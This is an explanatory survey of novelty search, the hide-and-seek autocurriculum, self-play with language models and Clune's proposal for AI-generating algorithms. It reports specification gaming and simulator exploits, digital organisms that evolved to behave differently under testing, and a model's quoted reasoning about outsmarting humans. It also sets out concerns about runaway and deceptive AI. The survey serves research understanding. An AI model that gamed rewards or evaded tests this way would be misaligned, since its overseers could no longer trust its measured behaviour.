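# Open-ended and multi-agent training: emergent strategies and the safety questions they raise

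## Novelty search and what open-endedness means

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Biological evolution is the usual example. The term comes from artificial life, a field that builds simulated worlds to study evolution, and AI researchers later applied it to training methods that have no fixed task. Machine learning usually relies instead on directed search, which optimises towards one stated objective. A directed search for a walking robot rewards distance walked, while an open-ended search might reward any way of moving that no earlier robot has used.

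The two approaches use mostly the same procedure. Evolutionary search starts from a population of candidates, such as small neural networks that each steer a robot. A program tests every candidate, picks some as parents, copies them with random changes and tests the copies. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, describe this cycle of evaluation, selection and mutation as common to every branch of the field. In a directed search, the program chooses parents using a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate by its progress towards the goal.

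Reinforcement learning does not need a population. An agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) counts the Go program AlphaGo among the systems that reached or passed human level this way. Competition between agents can therefore itself be a source of novelty.

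Any fitness or reward score is open to specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman and colleagues compare this to stories in which a genie grants a wish too literally.

### Deception

A score can also state the goal correctly and still steer the search into a dead end. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then both at the University of Central Florida, call this deception. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced novelty search as an answer to it, and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gave the full account. They illustrate deception with the woven finger trap, where pulling outwards achieves nothing and escape begins with pushing the fingers further in. A search that measured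 progress by how nearly free the fingers were would reject that first push. Lehman and Stanley call such moves stepping stones, meaning intermediate results that lead to the goal without looking like progress towards it.

Evolutionary researchers already had remedies for misleading scores. Some kept the population varied so that it would not converge on one dead end. Others trained candidates on easier tasks first and gradually raised the difficulty. Lehman and Stanley argue that a varied population still ends up following the misleading score, and that nobody can design the sequence of tasks without already knowing the stepping stones to the goal.

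### The algorithm, step by step

Novelty search selects candidates without regard to the goal. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only so that it can stop. Until then, it repeats four steps.

1. Run the candidate and record a short description of its behaviour. In a maze this can be just the coordinates of the point where the robot ended up.
2. Measure how far that description lies from its k nearest neighbours, looking both in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The average of these k distances is the novelty score.
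3. Select the candidates with the highest scores as parents of the next ones.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour x is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x and dist is whatever measure of behavioural difference the experimenter has chosen. The 2008 experiments used k = 15 and a threshold that moved. The program lowered it by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new archive entry, and raised it by 20% whenever more than four entries came in over the same stretch.

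Suppose that three earlier runs in a maze ended at (0,0), (1,0) and (4,0), that the exit is at (0,2), and that k = 2. A new run ends at (5,0). Its two nearest neighbours are (4,0), at distance 1, and (1,0), at distance 4, so its novelty score, the average of these distances, is 2.5. Another run ends at (1,1). Its nearest neighbours are (1,0), at distance 1, and (0,0), at distance √2, so it scores about 1.21. Novelty search keeps the run that ended at (5,0). A search for the exit keeps the other, because (1,1) is about 1.4 from the exit and (5,0) is about 5.4 from it. If there is a wall between (1,1) and the exit, the search for the exit has kept a run that ended in a dead end.

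The archive prevents a place from earning full credit twice. Once (5,0) is in it, a second run that ends there scores only 0.5.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search is not just a slow, exhaustive search. First, many different networks end up at the same spot in the maze, so the space of behaviours is far smaller than the space of networks. Second, their experiments used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with tiny networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so the search finds simple behaviours before complicated ones. Once it has found the easy ways of hitting a wall, a network has to avoid the wall to do something new.

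### The maze and the walking robot

The maze robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the exit, which it had to reach within a time limit. Lehman and Stanley drew two maps with dead ends close to the exit. On the harder map, the robot had to move well away from the exit before it could get there. They ran NEAT with identical settings and changed only the score, which was either the robot's final closeness to the exit, the novelty of its end point, or, as a control, a random number.

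In the second, harder task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, with one contact switch per foot as its only sensors. The directed search scored each gait by distance travelled. Novelty search described each gait by the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second, and it rewarded a new way of falling over as much as a new way of walking.

| Task | Runs per method | Novelty search | Directed search | Random selection |
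|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 | 40 solved, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 40 solved, after 56,334 | 21 solved |
| Hard maze | 40 | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 solved | 2 solved | not run |
| Walking robot | 50 | 4.04 m on average, best 13.7 m | 2.88 m on average, best 6.8 m | not run |

On the hard maze, using the exit's location to guide the search worked no better than selecting at random. The difference on the walking task was smaller, but it is harder to attribute to a quirk of the layout. More than 40% of the directed runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, a local optimum that gains a little distance but doesn't lead to better gaits, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. In the medium maze and on the walking task, novelty search also found networks about a third of the size of those found by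 directed search.

This result is limited evidence because the hard maze was designed to mislead the search, and straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress in any maze. Distance along the corridors would not have misled the search. But calculating that distance requires knowing the route to the solution, and Lehman and Stanley argue that nobody knows the route for ambitious problems.

The experimenter decides what counts as behaviour, which is a problem here because where the robot stopped is exactly the feature that matters for leaving a maze. Lehman and Stanley tested this choice by trying other descriptions of behaviour. Describing the whole route with 400 numbers made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid of 16 squares roughly tripled the effort, but the search still succeeded. When each robot was described only by its distance from the exit, just 11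 of 40 runs solved the maze, because robots in quite different places now looked the same. Novelty search can therefore work with a crude description, provided that it distinguishes the intermediate behaviours that lead to a solution. Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding from the results that novelty search is "better". Once it has found a solution, nothing in the method pushes it towards a more polished one.

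### "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned"

The wider argument grew out of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variants, and others could continue from the results. The University of Central Florida (2015) reported that Stanley was trying to breed more alien faces from an alien face when a car appeared, and that the theory came from wondering why. Another of the site's best-known images, a skull, took 74 generations to breed and descends from pictures that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

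Woolley and Stanley tested this with six images that Picbreeder users had already bred, so the algorithm was known to be capable of producing them. They made each image the target and ran the same algorithm with resemblance to the target as the score. The search produced needlessly large networks for the simpler images and failed to produce the more complex ones.

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) extends the argument to science, invention and careers. Its best example is the vacuum tube. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed them were not thinking about computers, and anyone who set out to build a computer a century earlier would have had no reason to work on them. Stanley and Lehman call an ambitious objective a "false compass". In passages reproduced in FoAM's reading notes on the book, they also say that setting an objective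 makes good sense when the goal is only one stepping stone away.

The historical cases are weaker evidence than the experiments. They are all successes, so they don't show how often undirected tinkering produced nothing useful. Picbreeder is also harder to interpret as evidence for novelty search, because its users selected images for their appeal rather than for novelty, and human taste strongly influences which images survive.

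### When there is too much to explore

That filter matters because searching for novelty alone works poorly when there are too many ways to be different. With two walls removed from the maze, a robot could keep reaching new places by wandering into empty space, without learning anything about corridors, and novelty search's success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. Directed search did no better. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) also reports that novelty search in a large behaviour space becomes "increasingly unfocused" and spends most of its effort in regions that will never lead to a promising solution.

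Novelty search also fills a space less densely as the number of dimensions grows. In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) grew archives by random mutation, accepted each new point only if it was far enough from the earlier ones, and estimated how densely the points filled the space. The points filled 43% of the space in two dimensions, 21% in three and 0.5% in six. The best possible arrangement in six dimensions fills 37%.

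The 400-number description probably did no harm because the walls and the robot's body ruled out most of the 400-dimensional routes, whereas the open maze had only two dimensions but no outer boundary. Novelty search suffers when behaviours can easily differ in ways that are irrelevant to the task, and a long description is a problem only if it allows more of these differences.

The replies all bring back some criterion for which behaviours are worth having. The simplest is to add novelty and fitness together. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) uses a weighted sum, and the experimenter has to choose the weight. Quality-diversity methods instead look for many different behaviours and a good version of each. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* describes the two main ones. MAP-Elites divides the behaviour space into a grid, keeps the best candidate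 in each cell and draws parents evenly from those candidates. Novelty search with local competition ranks candidates both by how sparsely populated their neighbourhood is and by how well they perform. Under either method, a clumsy walker in an unexplored part of the behaviour space can survive because it does not have to beat the best walker overall.

Another option is to have a person guide the search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes how novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains and combines it with human-led selection. People are slow, though, and language models could take their place. Hughes and colleagues argue that these models have learned human notions of what is interesting from vast amounts of human writing. A model can propose meaningful variations on a candidate and select the ones worth pursuing.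 Hughes and colleagues cite OMNI, a 2023 system that uses a language model to choose training tasks by how interesting they are. The drawback is that the search then depends on what the model selects as interesting, and the original argument for novelty search was that nobody can recognise a stepping stone in advance.

### A definition with an observer in it

Lehman and Stanley were willing to define open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, but they saw a problem with that definition. A maze search can go on forever producing robots that stop very close to where the last one stopped, and no human would care. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind add a second condition and define both relative to an observer.

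A system produces a sequence of artifacts: designs, game strategies, scientific papers. An observer who has seen everything up to time t predicts the artifact that will appear at a later time T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment t, and whichever future artifact you pick, a still later one will be harder to predict on average. The system is learnable if

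$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The second condition is that the observer's prediction of a fixed target T must improve when they see more of the history, up to t′ instead of t. A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. For example, a laboratory's papers are open-ended for a student from another laboratory if the later papers would have baffled the student at the start, but each one they read helps them understand the next.

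A television showing pure static is not open-ended because it fails the novelty condition. An observer can learn the overall distribution of the dots, but every future frame comes from that same distribution, so later frames are no harder to predict on average than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to new channels, each unrelated to the last, the observer may be surprised repeatedly, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence fails the learnability condition.

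The definition's first inequality sets no minimum on how much harder later artifacts must be, so ever smaller increases would satisfy it. Hughes and colleagues call the second inequality strict because every extra observation must help, and they suggest a version that tolerates occasional setbacks. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing new in a self-taught Go program, while an average player would eventually stop learning from it.

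Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time horizon. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a stream of automatically chosen tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period. They judged the language models of 2024 not to be open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot endlessly surprise an observer who has learned that dataset. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same two conditions, novelty and learnability, partly because novelty limits how well anyone checking a system today can foresee its later output. They place newer agents, which carry memory from one task to the next or modify themselves, somewhere between a static model and a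 fully open-ended system.

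## The hide-and-seek experiment of 2019

Competition between agents, unlike novelty search, can produce new behaviour without rewarding it directly. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) called this process an autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to teach a skill in stages. In an autocurriculum, the learning agents create the series themselves, as each agent's adaptation becomes the next challenge for the others.

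An agent stops learning once it has mastered its environment, so researchers have to keep building new environments by hand, which is about as laborious as designing video games. Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, call this the "problem problem" and saw a way out of it in interaction between agents. They use Go as an example. If a single player has a 19 × 19 board and only black stones, and tries to surround as much territory as possible, the best solution is a line of stones around the edge. Once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. With a second player using white stones, the game has occupied people for millennia. Cooperation can also produce a series of new challenges, or autocurriculum. For example, a group that protects a shared pasture by punishing overuse then has to settle who takes on the burden of punishing.

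The challenges do not necessarily produce lasting improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock gives way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Leibo and colleagues warn that an autocurriculum can cycle in the same way, especially if agents forget how to beat old strategies. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train agents against a wide range of earlier versions as well as the latest one.

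### The game

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, looked for an autocurriculum in a simulated world with movable objects. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent can move, grab a nearby object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees what is in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone and has 30 range sensors that measure the distance to its surroundings.

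An episode, or single game, lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earns any reward. At every later step, each hider receives +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and each seeker receives the opposite. Agents that stray too far outside the 18-metre-square play area lose 10 points. Agents receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

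The agents learned by self-play, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. All of them ran the same neural network, but each had its own observations and memory. During training, a second network with access to the whole arena, including what the agents could not see, estimated future reward.

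### Six strategies

Six strategies appeared in turn, and each one put pressure on the other team to change.

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders used the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, which gave them a fort. Chasing no longer worked.
3. After another 75 million, seekers dragged a ramp to the fort and jumped in. A fort was now safe only if the seekers had no ramp.
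4. Another 10 million episodes later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. At 380 million episodes in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the fort. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing.
6. Hiders responded by locking every box they were not using, as well as the ramps, before they built the fort.

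Surfing was possible because the simulation let agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were standing on the ground. If an agent was also grabbing the box underneath it, the box moved too. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. OpenAI wrote that the agents had developed strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported".

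The timing matters for predicting such a process. Surfing emerged about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, which had itself taken less than half that many to appear. Someone who had stopped training at 300 million episodes would have reported four strategies and had no obvious reason to expect a fifth.

The reward would not have helped much either, because when both teams improve at the same rate, their average rewards stay level, just as they do when neither team is learning. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they had discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. To see the stages, Baker and colleagues had to watch the games, measure how far the agents moved each kind of object, and count how many they locked. These measurements also showed some division of labour, with teams of two hiders locking 25% more boxes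 during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locking 36% more.

### What the progress depended on

Training in the standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the 110 million total of the rounded counts above. Baker and colleagues also varied the batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update. Halving it from 64,000 to 32,000 made little difference to the number of episodes needed. OpenAI reported that runs at 16,000 and 8,000 did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allotted to them, though longer runs might have.

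Giving the second network information about the whole arena was just as important. When the researchers limited that network to what an agent could see, with the same computing budget, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps.

Progress also depended on variety in the arena. With random walls, all six strategies appeared even when each team had only one agent and every game used seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, training stopped at four strategies, or at two if each team also had only one agent. In some of these reduced versions, the hiders never built a fort and instead carried boxes around as shields. Nobody specified the strategies, but the designers supplied much of what made them possible: lockable objects, a long head start for the hiders, and a new layout in every game.

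Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy space is bounded and that agents will probably not get beyond the six stages in this environment. The process therefore stops being open-ended, by the definition given earlier, once an observer has seen surf defence. They suggest that richer environments could lead to open-ended growth in complexity, but they are extrapolating from one environment and a few variants of it.

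### Curiosity and transfer

Was competition necessary, or would any push to explore have done? Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with intrinsic motivation, in which an agent earns reward for exploring. In their main version the program counts how often the agent has been in each state S and pays it

$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}$$

where N(S) is the count. The first visit to a state earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. When a state consisted only of the boxes' positions, agents moved around and pushed boxes a great deal. When it also included rotation and velocity, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. Novelty search has the same weakness in large behaviour spaces. A method designed for such spaces, random network distillation, did only slightly better.

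An advantage of hide-and-seek is that nobody had to pick out the interesting features of a state in advance. But the comparison is rough, because it measured how far agents and boxes moved. The conclusion that competition leads to more "human-relevant" skills also rests on the researchers' judgement of what they saw.

Testing the agents on new tasks is a better way to tell whether they had learned something general. Baker and colleagues gave them five such tasks, comparing their results with those of agents trained through count-based exploration and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher reward on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the count-based agents at remembering how many boxes had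 disappeared to each side. On building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as agents that started from scratch, but took slightly longer.

The shelter result is the most informative, because hiders already build shelters in the original game. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with that game to be easy to reuse. A further test supports this: on the building tasks, agents taken from the running-and-chasing stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Memory for places did improve, with agents from the last stage doing 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competition can lead to elaborate behaviour, but weak evidence that it leads to general ability.

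### Exploiting the simulator

Surfing was one of several such surprises. Some hiders ran out of the arena behind a shield of boxes, and agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. All of this is close to specification gaming, but surfing is an odd case because the seekers did find hiders, as the designers wanted. The designers just hadn't intended for an agent to be able to propel a box while standing on it.

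Lehman and colleagues collected similar stories from digital evolution. One came from NERO, a video game whose players trained robots by evolution and put up walls to teach them to walk around obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that used a little-known bug in the game engine to take them straight up the walls, and the developers had to fix the bug. In hide-and-seek, the researchers left the physics unchanged and the hiders developed a counter-strategy, although small teams could not always carry it out in time.

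However, competition does not reliably correct behaviour that the designers dislike. In another version of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and boxed them in. This strategy, which the researchers describe as completely surprising, earned the reward more effectively than the expected fort and needed no flaw in the physics.

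Fixing one exploit can also lead to another. In another story from the collection, Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve faster replication. His program tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then made those inputs match the ones in the normal environment, but the organisms evolved again. They only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test. He succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

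Baker and colleagues connected their result to safety research. They called for ways to generate environments without these unwanted behaviours, and cited both Lehman and colleagues and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that set out accident risks in machine learning. This treats the exploits as a fault in the environment, which fits surfing well but fits the trapped seekers less well, because there the environment worked as designed. Training reinforced both using a ramp, which the researchers expected, and riding a box, which they did not, because both raised the seekers' reward.

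### Self-play with language models

In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied the same idea to language models. The work closest to hide-and-seek is *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), which used Car Tag, a game in which a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle has 1,000 steps to catch a slower but more agile evader. The language model wrote the programs that played the game, 250 for each side, and in the main versions it received the scores of earlier programs before writing the next one. One version kept improving a single program per side, one used novelty search, and one combined the two in a quality-diversity method.

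The programs ranged from simple rules of thumb to methods that searched ahead through possible moves. The novelty version explored widely but had trouble producing good evaders, and the combined version had the best overall mix of variety and quality. However, in a control where the model rewrote programs without seeing any scores, it still produced pursuers that rated above human-designed ones. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model already knew the relevant methods from textbooks and public code. If so, the competition added little. Feedback made much more difference in their second experiment, on attacking and defending a language model's safeguards.

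In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a negotiation game, learning only from who won. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, improved from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks, although its training included no benchmark-related problems. The hide-and-seek experiment mostly failed to show this kind of transfer. Part of the gain did not need self-play, since the same model reached 39.7% by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger one. Models with more prior training gained less, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improving by 2.0 points.

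SPIRAL also tested the central claim about autocurricula by replacing the improving opponent with a fixed one. Against a fixed Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than under self-play, where its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%. As in hide-and-seek, the game score poorly reflected what the agent was learning. Liu and colleagues also report a failure they call "thinking collapse", in which the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing unless they corrected for the different chances of winning in each role.

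Other systems drop the game and have a model set problems for itself. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, one model both proposes and solves tasks about short Python programs. A task has three parts: a program, an input and an output. The model hides one part and tries to work it out from the others, or from several examples when the missing part is the program. Running the code checks both that the task is valid and that the answer is right. If s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, the proposer's reward is

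$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer earns 0.8 for a task that the solver completes in two attempts out of ten, and nothing for a task that the solver always or never completes. It therefore gains most from tasks that the solver completes only rarely.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained on problems that people had chosen. The autocurriculum seems to have contributed only a little of this gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in a test on a related model, the average was just 1.4 points lower than when they trained both the proposer and the solver.

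The run based on Llama-3.1-8B also produced some worrying reasoning. In one example, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment", report several such instances, and conclude that the method still needs human oversight. A passage like this is not good evidence that the model had adopted such an aim. But the reward depended on the answer and its format, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from writing it.

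By 2026 the word autocurriculum had taken on a broader meaning. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it for training in which a model chooses which existing problems to practise based on its own performance, with no second agent. They prove that this can sharply reduce the number of worked examples the model needs. Models that also invent the problems often keep returning to concepts they already know. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes systems that draw material for new problems from outside documents to avoid this.

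Another difficulty is specification gaming by the problem-setter. Bailey, Wen and colleagues argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) that self-play with language models stalls in long runs because the setter learns to produce needlessly complicated problems, which are hard enough to earn reward but teach the solver nothing useful. They worked with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, the setter wrote a related, easier one. Without further safeguards, more than 80% of the setter's problems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", a far higher share than in the original set.

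To fix this, they added a third role, the Guide, played by a copy of the same starting model. It scores each problem for relevance to the unproved statement and for clarity, and the setter's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score much like the one in Absolute Zero. With the Guide, the problems stayed clean. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had trained on these same statements and tried them many more times. In a fairer comparison, with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point, Bailey and colleagues estimate that their method would eventually solve 7% more.

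Bailey and colleagues first ran a long trial, read the problems it generated, and changed the Guide's instructions to mark down problems with the flaws they found.

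## Clune's proposal for algorithms that generate AI

In all of these systems, people still designed the neural network, the learning method, and the world or set of problems that the agents started from. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed automating all three in *AI-GAs* (2019). An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from something simple and learn by itself how to produce general AI, which Clune loosely defines as AI at least as smart as humans.

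Clune contrasts his proposal with the "manual" path, which he thinks most AI researchers are following without spelling out where it leads. These researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence, such as better forms of memory or exploration, and Clune lists more than 50 candidates. Someone would then have to combine the right versions into one working machine. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined about six to thirteen building blocks. He thought the full job might need a large team working for years, as in the Apollo programme.

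Clune argues for the alternative partly from the history of machine learning, where learned components have tended to replace hand-designed ones. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program everything by hand. They then wrote detectors for features such as edges and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained whole networks directly on images, which worked better. Clune expects learned components to replace the hand-designed parts of machine learning itself.

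Clune also argues that the approach can work because evolution, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind. This shows that an intelligence-generating algorithm is possible, but not that anyone has enough computation to run one. Clune acknowledges that evolution needed an unfathomable amount of computation, and he is betting that researchers can extract the principles that made it work without needing a planet-sized computer. A single success is also little evidence of how likely evolution is to produce intelligence, since intelligent observers could only have evolved on a planet where it did.

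Clune thought that an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of this would justify a corresponding share of research funding.

### The three pillars

Clune calls the parts to be automated the three pillars.

- **Architectures.** A program searches for ways of wiring a neural network that make it learn well. By 2019, such searches had already beaten human designs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
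- **Learning algorithms.** In meta-learning, an outer training process makes a network better at learning new tasks. One method, MAML, looks for starting weights from which ordinary training can master a new task quickly. Another trains a network whose internal activity does the learning, so that its weights need not change when it meets a new task.
- **Environments.** An algorithm generates the tasks or worlds that agents learn from, in an order that suits what they can already do.

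Clune considers generating environments the least understood pillar and probably the hardest. Self-play is only a partial solution, because it changes the opponents but not the rest of the world. He writes that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. The hide-and-seek experiment, published later that year, fits this view, since its agents stopped finding new strategies after six.

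An environment generator needs a reward of its own. Rewarding it for making agents more intelligent would require a measure of intelligence, and even a good measure would probably mislead the search. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. The test gives no guidance until the search has already produced something about as intelligent as a child. Clune suggests rewarding an environment if it meets two conditions instead:

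- Agents trained in earlier environments learn to perform well in it faster than agents that start from scratch.
- Agents make progress in it, which means that it is neither too easy nor too hard for them.

A building whose doors open only to random codes would fail the first condition, because nothing learned elsewhere helps with guessing the codes. An empty corridor would fail the second condition for an agent that can already walk. The conditions resemble the learnability and novelty that Hughes and colleagues later required of an open-ended system, if the agent is treated as the observer. Clune presents them as a starting point for experiments and doesn't expect any of his suggestions to simply work.

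An AI-GA doesn't have to be open-ended, though. Someone could give it the single goal of producing an AI that passes the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human, and it would stop once it succeeded. Conversely, an algorithm that endlessly invented new music would be open-ended without ever producing general AI. Clune prefers the open-ended version because he expects a search aimed directly at such a distant goal to get stuck.

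### POET

Clune's main example of generating environments is *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm he developed with Stanley, Lehman and others. POET generates two-dimensional obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot. A few numbers set the height of each course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground. Each course has its own walker, a small neural network that controls the robot. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves the course if it reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

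POET starts with one flat course and an untrained walker. It then repeats the following steps, training constantly and doing the rest at intervals.

1. Train each walker on its own course.
2. Copy courses whose walkers score at least 200, and randomly change some of the numbers that define them.
3. Discard new courses where the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and give priority to the most novel of the rest. In the main runs, POET kept up to 20 courses active and dropped the oldest to make room.
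4. Try each walker on the other courses. If a visiting walker beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

Wang and colleagues call the replacement step transfer. In one run, the walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps and placed a copy of this walker on it, which kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations the copy learned to stand up and jump, and at iteration 1,175 it replaced the crouching walker on the flat course. With further training there, it reached a score of 349. The crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of computation, and it still did not stand up after another 3,000 iterations without transfer.

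Such transfers were common. In each of the three main runs, POET made about 19,000 attempts to replace a walker, and roughly half succeeded. All three runs also produced solutions to some of the hardest class of courses, which combine high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off in three further runs, POET solved none of these courses.

Training directly on POET's courses did much worse. On three of them, the best scores from five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles rather than risk a fall. Gradually raising the difficulty towards a chosen course, with as much computation as POET used, often worked for the easier targets but failed for the harder ones. But the comparison favours POET, because it had already solved the target courses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot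 guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

POET can also produce only what those few numbers describe, so it will never invent a door or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the successor paper, adds that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Clune wanted generators that could produce any possible learning environment, a property he calls "Darwin Complete". His group had begun with Generative Teaching Networks, which produce training data for another network. In an early test, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from generated images than from real ones. The generated images looked nothing like digits, so a person inspecting them could not have told what the student was learning.

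### Clune's warnings

*AI-GAs* also lists the dangers of this research. Clune's greatest concern was that it is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that leads to intelligence superior to our own. The necessary parts might achieve little until someone combined them with enough computing power, and the first scientist to do so might not realise what they had done until afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

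Clune also expects people to have less control over the resulting AI's values than if they had built it piece by piece. A researcher who copied evolution's violent competition might produce an AI that is violent or deceptive because those traits helped it survive in its simulated world. This could happen by accident, or on purpose if an organisation believed that ruthless competition was the fastest route to general AI.

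The AI systems an AI-GA produces would probably also be opaque. Someone who assembles a machine from parts knows roughly what each part is for, whereas an AI-GA would produce a large and unfamiliar network. Clune notes that this may make little difference in the end, since people already struggle to understand much smaller networks of their own design. He thinks safety depends most on how well people understand these systems around the time they first become very powerful.

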